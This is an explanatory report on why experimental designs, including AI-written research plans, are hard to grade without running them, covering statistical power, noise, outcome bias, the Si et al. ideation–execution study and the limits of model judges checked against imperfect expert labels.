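# The ground-truth problem in judging an experimental design without running the experiment

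## What a grader of an experimental design is asked to judge

An experimental design is a plan for an experiment that specifies the question, the conditions to compare, the sample, the measure, the analysis and the rule for reaching a conclusion. Execution means carrying out the plan and obtaining a result. People often judge designs before execution, as when a supervisor reviews a student's plan or a funder reads a proposal. In the last few years, AI systems have begun to write designs in bulk, and developers have begun to use other AI systems to grade them. Human and AI graders both face the ground-truth problem, which is that they see only the plan, but some of what makes it good or bad can be learned only by running the experiment.

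### An example: removing duplicated text

Language models learn from very large collections of text, and much of the text on the web occurs more than once (mirrored pages, templates, reposted articles). Engineers often remove the repeats before training, which they call deduplication. An experimenter can test whether this raises a small language model's accuracy by training several models with deduplication and several without. Here is one possible design, with illustrative numbers.

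- Question: does deduplication raise the accuracy of a model with about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets)?
- Conditions: web text as collected, and the same text after a program has removed near-identical documents. The model's architecture, the training settings and the amount of text stay the same.
- Sample: ten models, five per condition, each with its own random starting point and its own random draw of text.
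- Measure: the share of correct answers on a fixed set of multiple-choice tests, or benchmarks.
- Analysis: the difference between the two average scores, with a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation between training runs.
- Decision rule: deduplication helps if the whole interval lies above zero, and hurts if it lies below. If the interval includes zero but stays within one percentage point on either side, any effect is too small to bother with. A wider interval around zero leaves the question open.

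Researchers have run versions of this experiment. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained models on the original and deduplicated versions of C4, a public collection of web text. They measured how well the models predicted unseen text and how much of the models' output copied training data verbatim, but not benchmark accuracy. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Hugging Face came closer to the plan above in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They trained two models of 1.71 billion parameters on each version of their data, changed nothing else between versions, and compared average scores on eight benchmarks. The two groups started from much the same question, but their designs differ because choosing what to measure is part of designing an experiment.

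*Idea2Plan* (2025), a study of AI research planning, also includes the key literature and a section on resources, compliance and ethics in a plan. Computer scientists tend to use "baseline" for the condition they compare a new method with. These differences are small enough that the six parts above will suffice.

### What "good" can mean

A design can be good in at least five respects, and it can have one of these qualities without the others.

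A design is sound if it could test its hypothesis and support the intended conclusion. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that the inventor of an experiment has to derive an observable difference between the competing hypotheses, then find a series of actions that produces the intervention without confounding factors, which are other differences that could explain the result. If the deduplicated text in the example had also gone through a spam filter, a higher score might come from the filter. If the experimenter trained only one model with deduplication and one without, the gap between their scores might be luck. For this reason, Penedo and colleagues trained two models on each dataset version, with different random samples and starting points, and averaged their scores.

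Informativeness is how much one should expect the result to change what people believe about the question. A flawless test of something everybody already knows is not very informative. Neither is a test on benchmarks so hard that every small model guesses, since both conditions then score at chance whatever the truth is. Penedo and colleagues chose benchmarks on which models of this size scored above chance, improved fairly steadily during training and varied little between runs. The length of training also matters. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), another project on web training data, the effect of deduplication does not usually show after training on a small number of tokens (words or pieces of words), so its comparison used 350 billion tokens per model. We would learn almost nothing from a ten-model plan with very short training. One could also call that flaw a problem of soundness, since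 the two qualities overlap here.

The example question is still open, and nobody could answer it for a new collection of text with much confidence. In *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the Hugging Face work to many languages, the benefit of deduplication differed markedly between languages, with no visible relation to how much text a language has. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, treat how many copies of each repeated passage to keep as a problem that existing methods handle badly.

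Feasibility depends on who will run the experiment. Penedo and colleagues trained over 70 models and estimate the total at 80,000 hours on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor, or roughly 1,100 hours a model. At that average, the ten-model plan would take about 11,000 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI models and human experts choose experiments, allows 40 H100 hours for each attempt. The same plan would be ordinary work for Penedo and colleagues but impossible within *TasteVal*'s limit.

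A design is efficient if it uses few resources to get its answer. Jaffe and Sherburn base their whole measure on efficiency. A researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the computing time counts as twice as good at choosing experiments. In the deduplication example, using models a tenth of the size would take far less computing time, but they would answer the question nearly as well only if the effect carries over from small models to larger ones.

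A grader also judges how important the question is, which depends on what people need to know. Importance can conflict with informativeness. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, an essay from Los Alamos National Laboratory, DeBardeleben (2026) points out that a rare event with grave consequences may deserve an experiment even when the expected gain in information is modest. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) leave novelty and value to human researchers and train their model only to plan for goals that people have already set.

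Not all studies of AI-written experiments separate these qualities, and those that do can define them differently. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had AI models propose small experiments based on recent papers and collected separate ratings of whether each was sound, valuable, new and informative. "Sound" there means that the finished experiment was valid and followed its plan, and "informative" means that reviewers could read the evidence as for, against or mixed. Both terms describe an experiment that has already been run. A grader who has only the plan must instead judge soundness by what the design could support, and must predict how informative the evidence would be.

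### Why a good design can find nothing

Whether the hypothesis is true is not one of the five qualities. Suppose the ten-model experiment finds a difference of 0.1 percentage points, with an interval from −0.4 to 0.6. This is a null result, meaning a failure to find an effect, but the design has worked because the decision rule settles, for practical purposes, that deduplicating this text is not worth doing for the sake of accuracy. Now suppose a plan with only one model each way shows a gain of two points, and deduplication really does help. The conclusion is correct, but the design is still bad because chance could easily have produced the same gain.

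Something close to the first case happened to Penedo and colleagues. They had text from 96 dated snapshots of the web and removed duplicates across all of them at once, working from the newest snapshot back to the oldest. They expected higher benchmark scores, but after training on 350 billion tokens, the models scored little better than models trained on the text with its duplicates left in. To find out why, they took one snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the tenth of its text that had survived and another on the text the procedure had removed (after deduplicating it within that snapshot). The surviving text was worse, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. They then deduplicated each snapshot separately, and this version matched the strong public dataset they were measuring against. A grader who marked the first comparison down for its disappointing result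 would have penalised the experiment that exposed the fault.

### Why evaluators want a verdict before execution

A scientific agent is an AI system that plans experiments and sometimes also runs and interprets them. In their survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent only if it selects the next action itself in at least one stage of research, which excludes a chatbot that a person steers at every step. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, list the components these systems tend to share: a language model with access to published literature, tools for running code, several copies of the model in different roles (usually including a critic), repeated revision and some form of memory. A minority also operate laboratory equipment. In the case studies of *Can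 AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents reviewed the literature, formed hypotheses and spent hundreds of hours of processor time on real experiments.

Proposals take much less compute to produce than to test. In one study, *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), five kinds of agent produced 219,655 usable research ideas. These ideas are less than full designs, but even if testing each one took only the 40 H100 hours of one *TasteVal* attempt, a single H100 would need about a thousand years to test them all.

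The gap is even wider outside computing. Bisht and colleagues compare how long different fields need to check a claim. A program can verify a mathematical proof in seconds. Calculating a new material's stability takes hours and gives only an approximation, and trying to make the material can take months and yield a result that itself needs interpreting. DeBardeleben adds limits that more computing can't remove, such as a particle accelerator's running time, a telescope's observing schedule, or the safety review that a facility may require before an instrument can start. He describes selection as happening twice, first when a system decides which ideas merit more computation and again when a laboratory admits a small fraction of them. A person or program has to rank designs at both points, before any results exist.

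Developers also want to score designs before they are run, so that they can train models on the scores. Goel and colleagues had a language model write plans for 6,872 research goals taken from machine-learning papers, with each plan scored so that the model would learn to write higher-scoring ones. The method compares several plans for the same goal, and running them all would be slow and expensive even in machine learning. In medicine it would also raise ethical objections, particularly early in training, when many of the plans may be flawed.

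### Ground truth and its stand-ins

Ground truth is the correct answer used to score a judgement. For some tasks it is easy to get. If a developer asks an AI system for a program that sorts names into alphabetical order, a tester can run the program on lists whose correct order is already known and compare the results. Tests can miss a bug, but they don't require anyone to form an opinion of the code. Formal proofs can be checked even more reliably, because a proof checker accepts or rejects each step mechanically. Ding and colleagues similarly rank the available checks on AI research, with proof checkers at the top, then tests that a computer can run and physical experiments, and human judgement and the opinion of a language model near the bottom.

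Goel and colleagues say the ideal way to evaluate a research plan is to implement it and observe the results, but they explain why they have to do without this. Evaluators instead use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the ground truth they don't have.

One possible proxy is closeness to a reference design, which is taken from a published study and used as an answer key. The grading instructions of *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026) use "Ground Truth" to mean the design extracted from the original paper. This report treats that design as a proxy because another design might have tested the same question equally well. For example, *Idea2Plan* notes that two sound plans may use different but comparable datasets.

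The grader is often a model judge, a language model that scores another system's output. *ReasFlow* (2026), for instance, uses a model judge to rate "design soundness" from 1 to 10, based on the plan's baselines, measures, ablation studies (runs that leave out one component to see what it contributes) and internal logic. On this scale, a plan missing one baseline should score 7 or 8.

A rubric is a written list of criteria with points for each. A rubric for the deduplication plan might include one point for giving both conditions the same amount of text, another for using more than one training run per condition, and another for naming the benchmarks in advance. A grader, frequently a model judge, still has to decide whether the plan meets each criterion.

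A grader receives the ten-model plan and must judge, before any model trains, whether it is sound, informative, feasible, efficient and worth the trouble. Parts of that judgment depend on facts that the plan does not contain, such as how much the scores will vary from run to run. Those facts may stay unknown unless somebody runs the experiment, and even then the outcome is a difference in accuracy, not a grade for the design. A developer who wants to check the grader, or to train a scientific agent on its scores, therefore has no certain answer to compare the grader's scores with. The developer must choose a proxy and find some reason to believe that designs that do well on it are good.

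## Why the written plan does not settle whether the design is good

Choosing a design is a bet. The experimenter commits time and money before seeing the result, and whether that pays off depends partly on facts about the world and partly on chance. One way to measure the quality of a bet is to average over the ways it could turn out. For a design *d*, the average is

$$Q(d) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta) \sum_{y} P(y \mid \theta, d)\, U(d, y, \theta)$$

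The letter θ (theta) stands for a possible state of the world, such as one where deduplication raises accuracy by one point and scores vary little between training runs. P(θ) is the probability of that state, given what people know before the experiment. P(*y* | θ, *d*) is the probability of getting result *y* if θ is the true state and someone carries out design *d*. U is the usefulness of that result minus the cost of the experiment. A result that leads people to a true conclusion they did not already hold has a high U, and a misleading result can have a negative one. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) similarly treat the quality of any decision as depending on the probabilities of its outcomes and how desirable they are.

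The written plan supplies little beyond *d*. It fixes the conditions, the number of training runs and the decision rule, so a reader can work out which conclusion would follow from each result. But it does not contain P(θ). The chance of each result depends on how noisy the scores are and whether the equipment works, and how useful a result is depends on what the audience already believed. Two careful graders can therefore disagree about Q(*d*) without either making a mistake.

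"Quality" is also slightly ambiguous. Q(*d*) averages over every state the world might be in, but "quality" could instead mean how well the design does in the world's actual state, averaging only over chance. Running the experiment many times would reveal that second number but not Q(*d*), which depends on what it was reasonable to believe at the start.

### Effect size and noise

The easiest part of the average to calculate is power, the probability that the experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It depends on the size of the effect, Δ, and on the standard deviation σ, which measures how far scores typically fall from their average when training runs differ only by chance. To compare two conditions, an experimenter needs this many runs in each:

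$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2}{(\Delta/\sigma)^2}$$

The two z values come from the bell curve. The first is 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate, and the second is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%.

A smaller version of the deduplication plan, with four training runs per condition, could have high or low power without any change in its wording. If the true gain is 1 point and the standard deviation is 0.5, the formula gives 3.9 runs for 80% power, and four runs give about 81%. Power drops to about 20% if the true gain is only 0.4 points, or if the gain is 1 point but the standard deviation is 1.25, because only the ratio of the two matters. Restoring 80% power would then take 25 runs per condition, or about 55,000 H100 hours instead of 9,000 at Penedo and colleagues' average compute per model. These figures use the normal approximation and treat the standard deviation as known.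 An experimenter who must estimate it from the same eight models has less power.

Two graders read the plan and agree that the standard deviation is 0.5. Both count a detected gain as worth 1 and anything else as 0, and ignore costs. The first thinks a 1-point gain is 80% likely and a 0.4-point gain 20% likely, so Q(*d*) is about 0.69. The second reverses these probabilities and gets 0.32.

Published work is only a limited guide to how large an effect will be. Penedo and colleagues gained little from deduplicating all their snapshots together. *Primus* (2025), a project that collected cybersecurity text from their dataset, repeated the test because its own collection was much smaller. It further trained an existing eight-billion-parameter model on 0.23 billion tokens of deduplicated text and, separately, on the same amount of text with the duplicates left in. The model trained on deduplicated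 text did significantly better on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions. A planner who relied on the earlier result would have expected far too small an effect.

Noise is just as hard to look up, because it depends on the measure. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting points. The standard deviation of their scores, averaged over training, was 0.21 points on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions, and 2.15 points on COPA, which has 100. By the formula, detecting a 1-point gain with 80% power takes one run per condition on HellaSwag and 73 on COPA.

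Someone planning to train models of 1.5 billion parameters could find a precedent for almost any assumption:

- In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), the average over ten tasks had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points across three models of 1.6 billion parameters. They shared the first 90% of their training, though, so full runs probably vary more.
- *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three separately trained models of three billion parameters.
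- *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes large swings in benchmark accuracy across eight runs at 1.3 billion parameters, even with the training data in a fixed order.

Testing adds noise of its own when a model picks its words partly at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine finished models 20 times each on mathematics problems and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The largest came from small tests, where one question is worth about three points.

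An experimenter can measure the noise by repeating one condition, but a few repeats give only a rough estimate. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained existing models further so that they would reason in Greek. Accuracy hardly changed, and for several weeks they blamed their training text and built five more collections of it. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed (the number that sets the random choices), and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Most of the differences they had been interpreting were smaller than the spread of those scores. With a standard deviation of 4.4, they calculated that 90% power would take about 11 runs per condition for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They had the budget for neither. Three runs also leave the standard deviation very uncertain,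 with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Across that interval, the number of runs needed to detect the largest effect ranges from 3 per condition to about 400.

Some effects are so large that none of this matters. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) compared training on the same text 8 times with training on it 16 times. The model's prediction error was higher with 16 repetitions for all six seeds, by an average of 0.524, roughly thirty times the standard deviation of the difference. Any one of the six pairs would have led to the right conclusion. The average difference in six new pairs was nearly the same, 0.509.

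### Feasibility and unwritten details

The deduplication plan has one condition in which "a program has removed near-identical documents", but that phrase doesn't specify how similar the documents must be or where the program looks for matches. Penedo and colleagues set their program to catch documents that were at least 75% similar and to keep one at random from each group. With the same settings, they reduced about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion when they compared documents across all 96 snapshots and to 20 trillion when they compared only within each snapshot, and both datasets fit the plan as written.

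Programs that remove repeated passages instead of whole documents have a less visible setting. Searching an entire web collection at once is expensive, so engineers often split it into pieces, called shards, and search each piece separately. Wang and colleagues work out what this does in an idealised case where copies land in shards at random and the program deletes every copy that shares a shard with another. If a passage occurs *C* times and there are *N* shards, the expected fraction of copies that survives is

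$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{C-1}$$

For a passage with 20 copies, that is 14% with ten shards and 83% with a hundred. The number of shards determines how much deduplication takes place here, though few people would think of it as part of an experimental design.

Execution can also fall short of the plan. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) compares training methods, generally with three seeds for each setting. In one setting, a run diverged (its training became unstable and failed), which left two. A plan seldom specifies whether to drop such a run, replace it or count it as a bad score. If one method makes failures more likely, dropping the failed runs would make that method look better than it is. Because of the computing cost, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining* ran most of its configurations once and repeated only the one on which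 its conclusions relied most.

Sometimes a forgotten setting changes which condition the experimenter measures. Kirouane and Petrocheilos wanted to test a model while it reasoned before answering, but a default in their software had turned the reasoning off without warning. Four processors ran for four hours in the wrong mode, and the output was saved under a file name that described the intended mode. They noticed because only 1.1% of the answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 24% in an earlier test of the same model.

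### Instruments and controls that fail in use

A plan that gives its measure as "accuracy on multiple-choice questions" leaves out how the scoring program will find the answer in each response. Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked their models to finish with a line naming the correct option, but their program searched the whole response and took the last option it found. A model that answered correctly and then explained why the other options were wrong could lose the point. On one test, this error gave the retrained model a false advantage of 29.8 points. The program also misread numbers in Greek notation, where 17.500 means seventeen thousand five hundred, but that changed the score on the mathematics questions by less than half a point. A reader of the plan could have worried about either problem but could not have told which was serious.

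It can be just as hard to tell in advance whether a benchmark will be too difficult for the models in the experiment. Madaan and colleagues tested their models on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test with four options per question. After 210 billion tokens of training, the models scored 25.9%, barely above chance, when they had to choose the letter of the answer, and 37.5% when they had to pick the most likely answer text instead. A larger model began to do better on the standard letter version only after about 800 billion tokens. Finding out when that version starts to register differences required training the models.

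Controls can mislead too. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) investigates which attention heads (small components that let a language model use earlier words) are responsible for a certain behaviour. Its control disables randomly chosen heads instead of the suspected ones. On one model, the baseline was 4.05% and the first reported random selection gave 36.05%, which suggested that disabling almost any heads would have a large effect. Eight further random selections averaged 8.02%. On a second model, the first random selection was representative. The plan contained a suitable control in both cases, but the first selection on one model happened to be very unusual.

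### What people already knew, and what else could explain the result

Suppose the four-run experiment has 81% power and a 2.5% chance of reporting a gain when there is none. If someone thinks deduplication is as likely to help as not, a reported gain raises their probability that it helps from 50% to 97%. Someone who was already 98% sure goes to 99.9%. The experiment is the same, but only the first person learns much from it. Expected information gain averages such changes over all possible results, so calculating it requires the prior probabilities. Kanke's *rTaste* found that experiments whose predictions failed could still be informative.

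How much we can learn from a result also depends on which rival explanations are true. Removing duplicates reduces repetition, but it also changes what kind of text is left. When Wang and colleagues inspected repeated passages, the most frequent ones were mainly page templates, advertisements and copyright notices, while passages with only a few copies included more ordinary prose. If models trained on the deduplicated text score higher, the cause might be less repetition or fewer advertisements. The ten-model plan would not distinguish between these causes, which matters to a researcher who wants to know whether repetition itself does harm, though not to an engineer deciding whether to use the program. A reader can think of this rival explanation from the plan alone, but finding out whether it is correct takes another experiment.

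Repeating the same experiment does not remove a rival explanation. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's work, all 12 retrained models appeared to have lost some common sense, by an average of 3 points, which looked like a well-replicated finding. When they asked the models the same 300 questions again but requested only the letter of the answer, the 3-point loss became a 1.7-point gain. The long answers had caused the apparent loss, and they had affected all 12 models.

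### Why one result does not settle it either

The quality of a design is an average over many draws of *y* in the formula. Executing the design once gives only one draw, so a developer cannot grade the design on that result alone.

Chance can produce a false gain or hide a real one. Suppose deduplication has no effect, the standard deviation is 1.25, and somebody trains only one model per condition. The deduplicated model will come out at least 1 point ahead about 29% of the time. The design with 81% power misses a real gain in about one execution out of five. A single run can also understate a model's performance. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) first reported one run of its proposed model, and that run turned out to be the worst of five when the model was trained with more seeds.

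A result does carry some information about the design. Imagine a grader who knows that deduplication gives a 1-point gain and thinks it equally likely that the four-run design has 81% power (because the noise is low) or 20% power (because it is high). If the experiment detects the gain, the grader should become about 80% confident that the power is 81%, and if it does not detect the gain, about 80% confident that the power is 20%. A grader who relied on this one result would still misjudge about one design in five, and each repeat of the experiment means training eight more models.

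People tend to give results more weight than this, a tendency called outcome bias. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated the quality of thinking behind medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician decides to operate on a man with heart pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information both times. Across all the matched pairs of cases, decisions with good outcomes scored 0.70 points higher. Seven of the last eight students said afterwards that outcomes should not count, but those seven showed the bias too.

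Students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't, so a later experiment used gambles with stated odds. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated his decision higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

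The finding from twenty students has held up in a larger sample. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings of the decision differed between the success and failure versions by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect in psychology. The difference was 0.64 among people who said the outcome should not matter.

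Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is fair evidence about the quality of a decision if the decision maker may have known things that the judge does not, and that it can improve the estimated probabilities for similar decisions later. Both points apply to research. A failed experiment may reveal that scores are noisier than anyone expected, and the next plan should allow for that. The first plan may still have been a reasonable choice given what its author could have known.

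Some journals try to avoid the bias by hiding the results from reviewers. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* describes a trial at the journal *BMC Psychology* in which reviewers first accept or reject a finished study on its rationale and methods alone. This protects well-designed studies that found nothing, but the reviewers face all the uncertainties described above, just like somebody grading a plan.

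### What a reader can see on paper

A reader who has only the plan can still confidently reject many designs. If a flaw makes the result useless in every state of the world, the average Q(*d*) is low whatever probabilities the reader assigns to those states, so the reader doesn't need to know which state is the real one.

Data leakage, where test questions or close copies appear in the training data, is a good example. Kirouane and Petrocheilos took their logic test and part of their training text from the same pool of problems, and 175 of the 450 test questions shared a 13-word sequence with the training text. They had checked their other sources for overlap but assumed that this pool was only for testing. A reviewer who saw the pool's name in the lists of both training and test sources could have caught the problem before training began.

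A reader can often spot an unsuitable measure as well. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) trained small models on C4, with and without extra deduplication, and tested how well they predicted held-out text from ordinary C4. The models trained on deduplicated text did worse. This didn't matter for the question being studied, how many times the same data can usefully be repeated, because the best number of repetitions was the same either way. But a reader can tell from a description of the experiment that it would be a poor test of whether deduplication helps, because the held-out text is more like the training set without extra deduplication.

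A reader can also spot missing controls in a written plan. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had been comparing single runs until a repeat with a new seed overturned five of their conclusions. They say this took one additional training run. A statistician reading the plan would have asked for the repeat. Because such flaws are recognisable in writing, evaluators can also plant them in plans to test whether a grader notices.

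Recognising a flaw is easier than judging how much damage it will do. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos removed the leaked questions, some models' scores moved by 0.7 points and others by as much as 22.2. Comparing single runs ruined their work, but it would have been adequate for comparing 8 and 16 repetitions, where the effect was much larger than the noise. A grader who rejects every plan with one run per condition will therefore exclude some good experiments. Approving a plan is even riskier, because a plan with no visible flaws may still have too little statistical power, a broken scoring program or an alternative explanation for its results that nobody has thought of.

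The table sets out when each quality becomes knowable. Power has its own row because so much of soundness and informativeness depends on it.

| Quality | Readable from the plan | Calculable under assumptions | Known after one execution | Known after many executions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Missing controls, data leakage, an unsuitable measure | Rate of wrong conclusions for a given effect and noise level | Some failures of instruments and controls | How often chance misleads the design (a shared confounding factor can stay hidden) |
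| Power | Number of runs per condition | Power for a given ratio of effect to noise | A rough estimate of the noise | How often the design detects the effect |
| Informativeness | Which results would count for or against the hypothesis | Expected change in belief, from stated prior probabilities | How far this result changed beliefs | The typical change in belief |
| Feasibility | Whether the stated needs fit the budget | Likely cost, from similar work | Actual cost and breakdowns | How often execution fails |
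| Efficiency | Obvious waste, such as a redundant condition | Expected benefit per unit of cost, against other designs | Cost of this one answer | Average cost of a correct answer |
| Importance | The question and who needs the answer | Value of a correct answer, for given stakes | Little that is new | Little that is new until people use the answer |

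## What the missing answer does to automated grading

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well judgements of research proposals hold up once the research is carried out. They recruited 43 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to carry out one research idea each. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Expert reviewers had scored all of the ideas as written proposals in an earlier study, and each idea received a second score after execution.

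Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning whether a person or a model had written it. The researchers had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and handed in their code and a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the finished projects. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

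| Measure | Experts' ideas: before | After | Change | Model's ideas: before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the experts' ideas on all four measures before execution and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores also fell significantly more than the experts' on every measure.

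The evidence for the reversal itself is weaker. If all 181 reviews count as separate observations, the experts' finished projects score significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. But several reviews of one project provide little evidence about whether experts or models write better ideas in general. When each idea counts once, none of the differences after execution is significant. The difference in how far the two groups' scores fell remains significant because it is based on each idea's change in score from before to after execution, which removes much of the variation between good and bad ideas.

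Early scores help pick the best ideas only if they predict later scores. In this study, the correlation between overall scores before and after execution was weak, at 0.16 for the experts' ideas and −0.09 for the model's, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. With so few ideas, these figures are very imprecise (the 95% interval for the experts' ideas runs from about −0.32 to 0.57), so the early reviewers may have predicted later scores moderately well or not at all.

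### What the two scores cannot separate

The fall in a project's score could come from the idea, the experimental design, the execution or the change of reviewers.

The researchers made about three design changes per project, such as choosing another dataset or adding a stronger baseline. One of the model's ideas relied on a dataset that, according to the researcher who received the idea, does not exist. Six others called for human raters, whom the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. A reviewer then criticised one of those projects for having no human evaluation. Leaving out all six did not change the conclusions, but the final scores are still for designs that the researchers had partly rewritten.

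Execution probably doesn't explain the difference between the two groups. Reviewers rated the projects almost equally faithful to the original ideas (6.48 for the experts' ideas and 6.42 for the model's) and gave both groups' code the same average score. These averages can't show whether any particular project failed because of its idea or because of a bug.

The review panel also changed between the two rounds, though some people served on both. If the later panel was equally stricter with both groups of ideas, both would have lost the same amount, and comparing their drops in score would still be valid. Greater strictness might account for the 0.63 points that the experts' ideas lost in overall score while their other scores hardly changed.

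The reviewers were also judging something different after the experiments were run. Beforehand, an effectiveness score was a forecast, and one reviewer called the outcome "pretty hard to predict". Afterwards, it measured how far the method had beaten existing ones, and a method that only matched them was supposed to get about 3 out of 10. A sound experiment showing that a promising method doesn't work would therefore score badly on effectiveness. Soundness, the measure closest to the quality of the design, was not among the four that reviewers scored both times.

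All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, and the model that wrote 24 of them dates from 2024. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, found no later results for this test, so nobody knows how large the gap is for current models. Repeating the test at the rates Si and colleagues paid would cost about $120,000 in fees for the researchers and reviewers, or nearly $3,000 per idea, plus computing costs. Most automated grading has to work without results from such tests.

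### Checking a judge against imperfect labels

A developer who builds a model judge needs an answer key to measure how often it is right. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that, for decisions in general, a list of the right choices is often hard to assemble and outcomes are a poor substitute. Developers usually rely on labels from experts instead, although experts make mistakes.

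Suppose every design is either sound or unsound, and experts label 100 designs, 85 of them correctly. The developer doesn't know which 15 labels are wrong. If the judge's accuracy is *a*, the labels' accuracy is ℓ and their errors are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = a\,\ell + (1-a)(1-\ell)$$

- A perfect judge disagrees with the 15 wrong labels and scores 85%.
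- A judge that is right 80% of the time scores 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15, or 71%.
- A judge that copies the experts' errors scores 100%, although it is right only 85% of the time. (Its errors are not independent, so the formula does not apply.)

A judge that copies the experts' labels, mistakes included, agrees with them more often than a perfect judge does. A developer who knew that the labels were 85% accurate, and that the judge's errors were independent of the experts', could infer from 71% agreement that the judge was 80% accurate. Without independence, the developer could infer much less. A judge that agrees with 85 of 100 labels could be perfect, or it could repeat all 15 of the experts' mistakes and add 15 of its own, which would make it right only 70% of the time.

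Label errors distort estimates of false approval, which means judging an unsound design to be sound, even more. Suppose 20 of the 100 designs are unsound, and the experts mislabel 15% of the sound designs and 15% of the unsound ones. They will mark 29 designs as unsound, 17 correctly and 12 wrongly. A perfect judge approves those 12, so it appears to approve 41% of unsound designs when it actually approves none.

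An accuracy of 85% is probably generous for research ideas. Li and Chen (2026) note in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* that the experts in the earlier study of written proposals agreed on only 56.1% of rankings, compared with 71.9% for reviewers of complete papers at one large machine-learning conference. As a rough guide, two reviewers who make independent errors on a yes-or-no question will agree about 56% of the time if each is right about 67% of the time.

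Published checks on model judges seldom measure how wrong the labels are. In *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, a human expert scored 60 plans with the same rubric as the model judge, and the two sets of scores agreed much better than chance. With only one expert score per plan, the check cannot show how often another expert would have disagreed. Both graders could also miss any flaw that the rubric leaves out. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a test of research ideas in which a language model gives every score, concedes that its safeguards fall short of validation. The study it considers most important, in which researchers would rate the ideas' novelty directly, has not been run.

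Developers can also fit a judge too closely to the labels they have. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the developers adjusted a judge's instructions until it matched human labels on 80% of 15 software projects. With the same instructions, it matched them on 51.9% of the full set of 54. If its score on the first 15 stayed the same, it matched them on only about 41% of the other 39.

### Errors that several judges share

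Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) collected four one-page plans for each of eight research projects, one from a specialist and one from each of three mid-2025 language models. Four human reviewers and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, scored the 32 plans from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them.

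The human reviewers gave the specialists' plans and the models' plans the same average score, 3.5. Claude gave the specialists' plans 3.6 and the models' plans 4.5, and ChatGPT gave them 3.5 and 4.4. A developer who checked one model's grades against the other's would have been reassured to find that they agreed on which plans were better.

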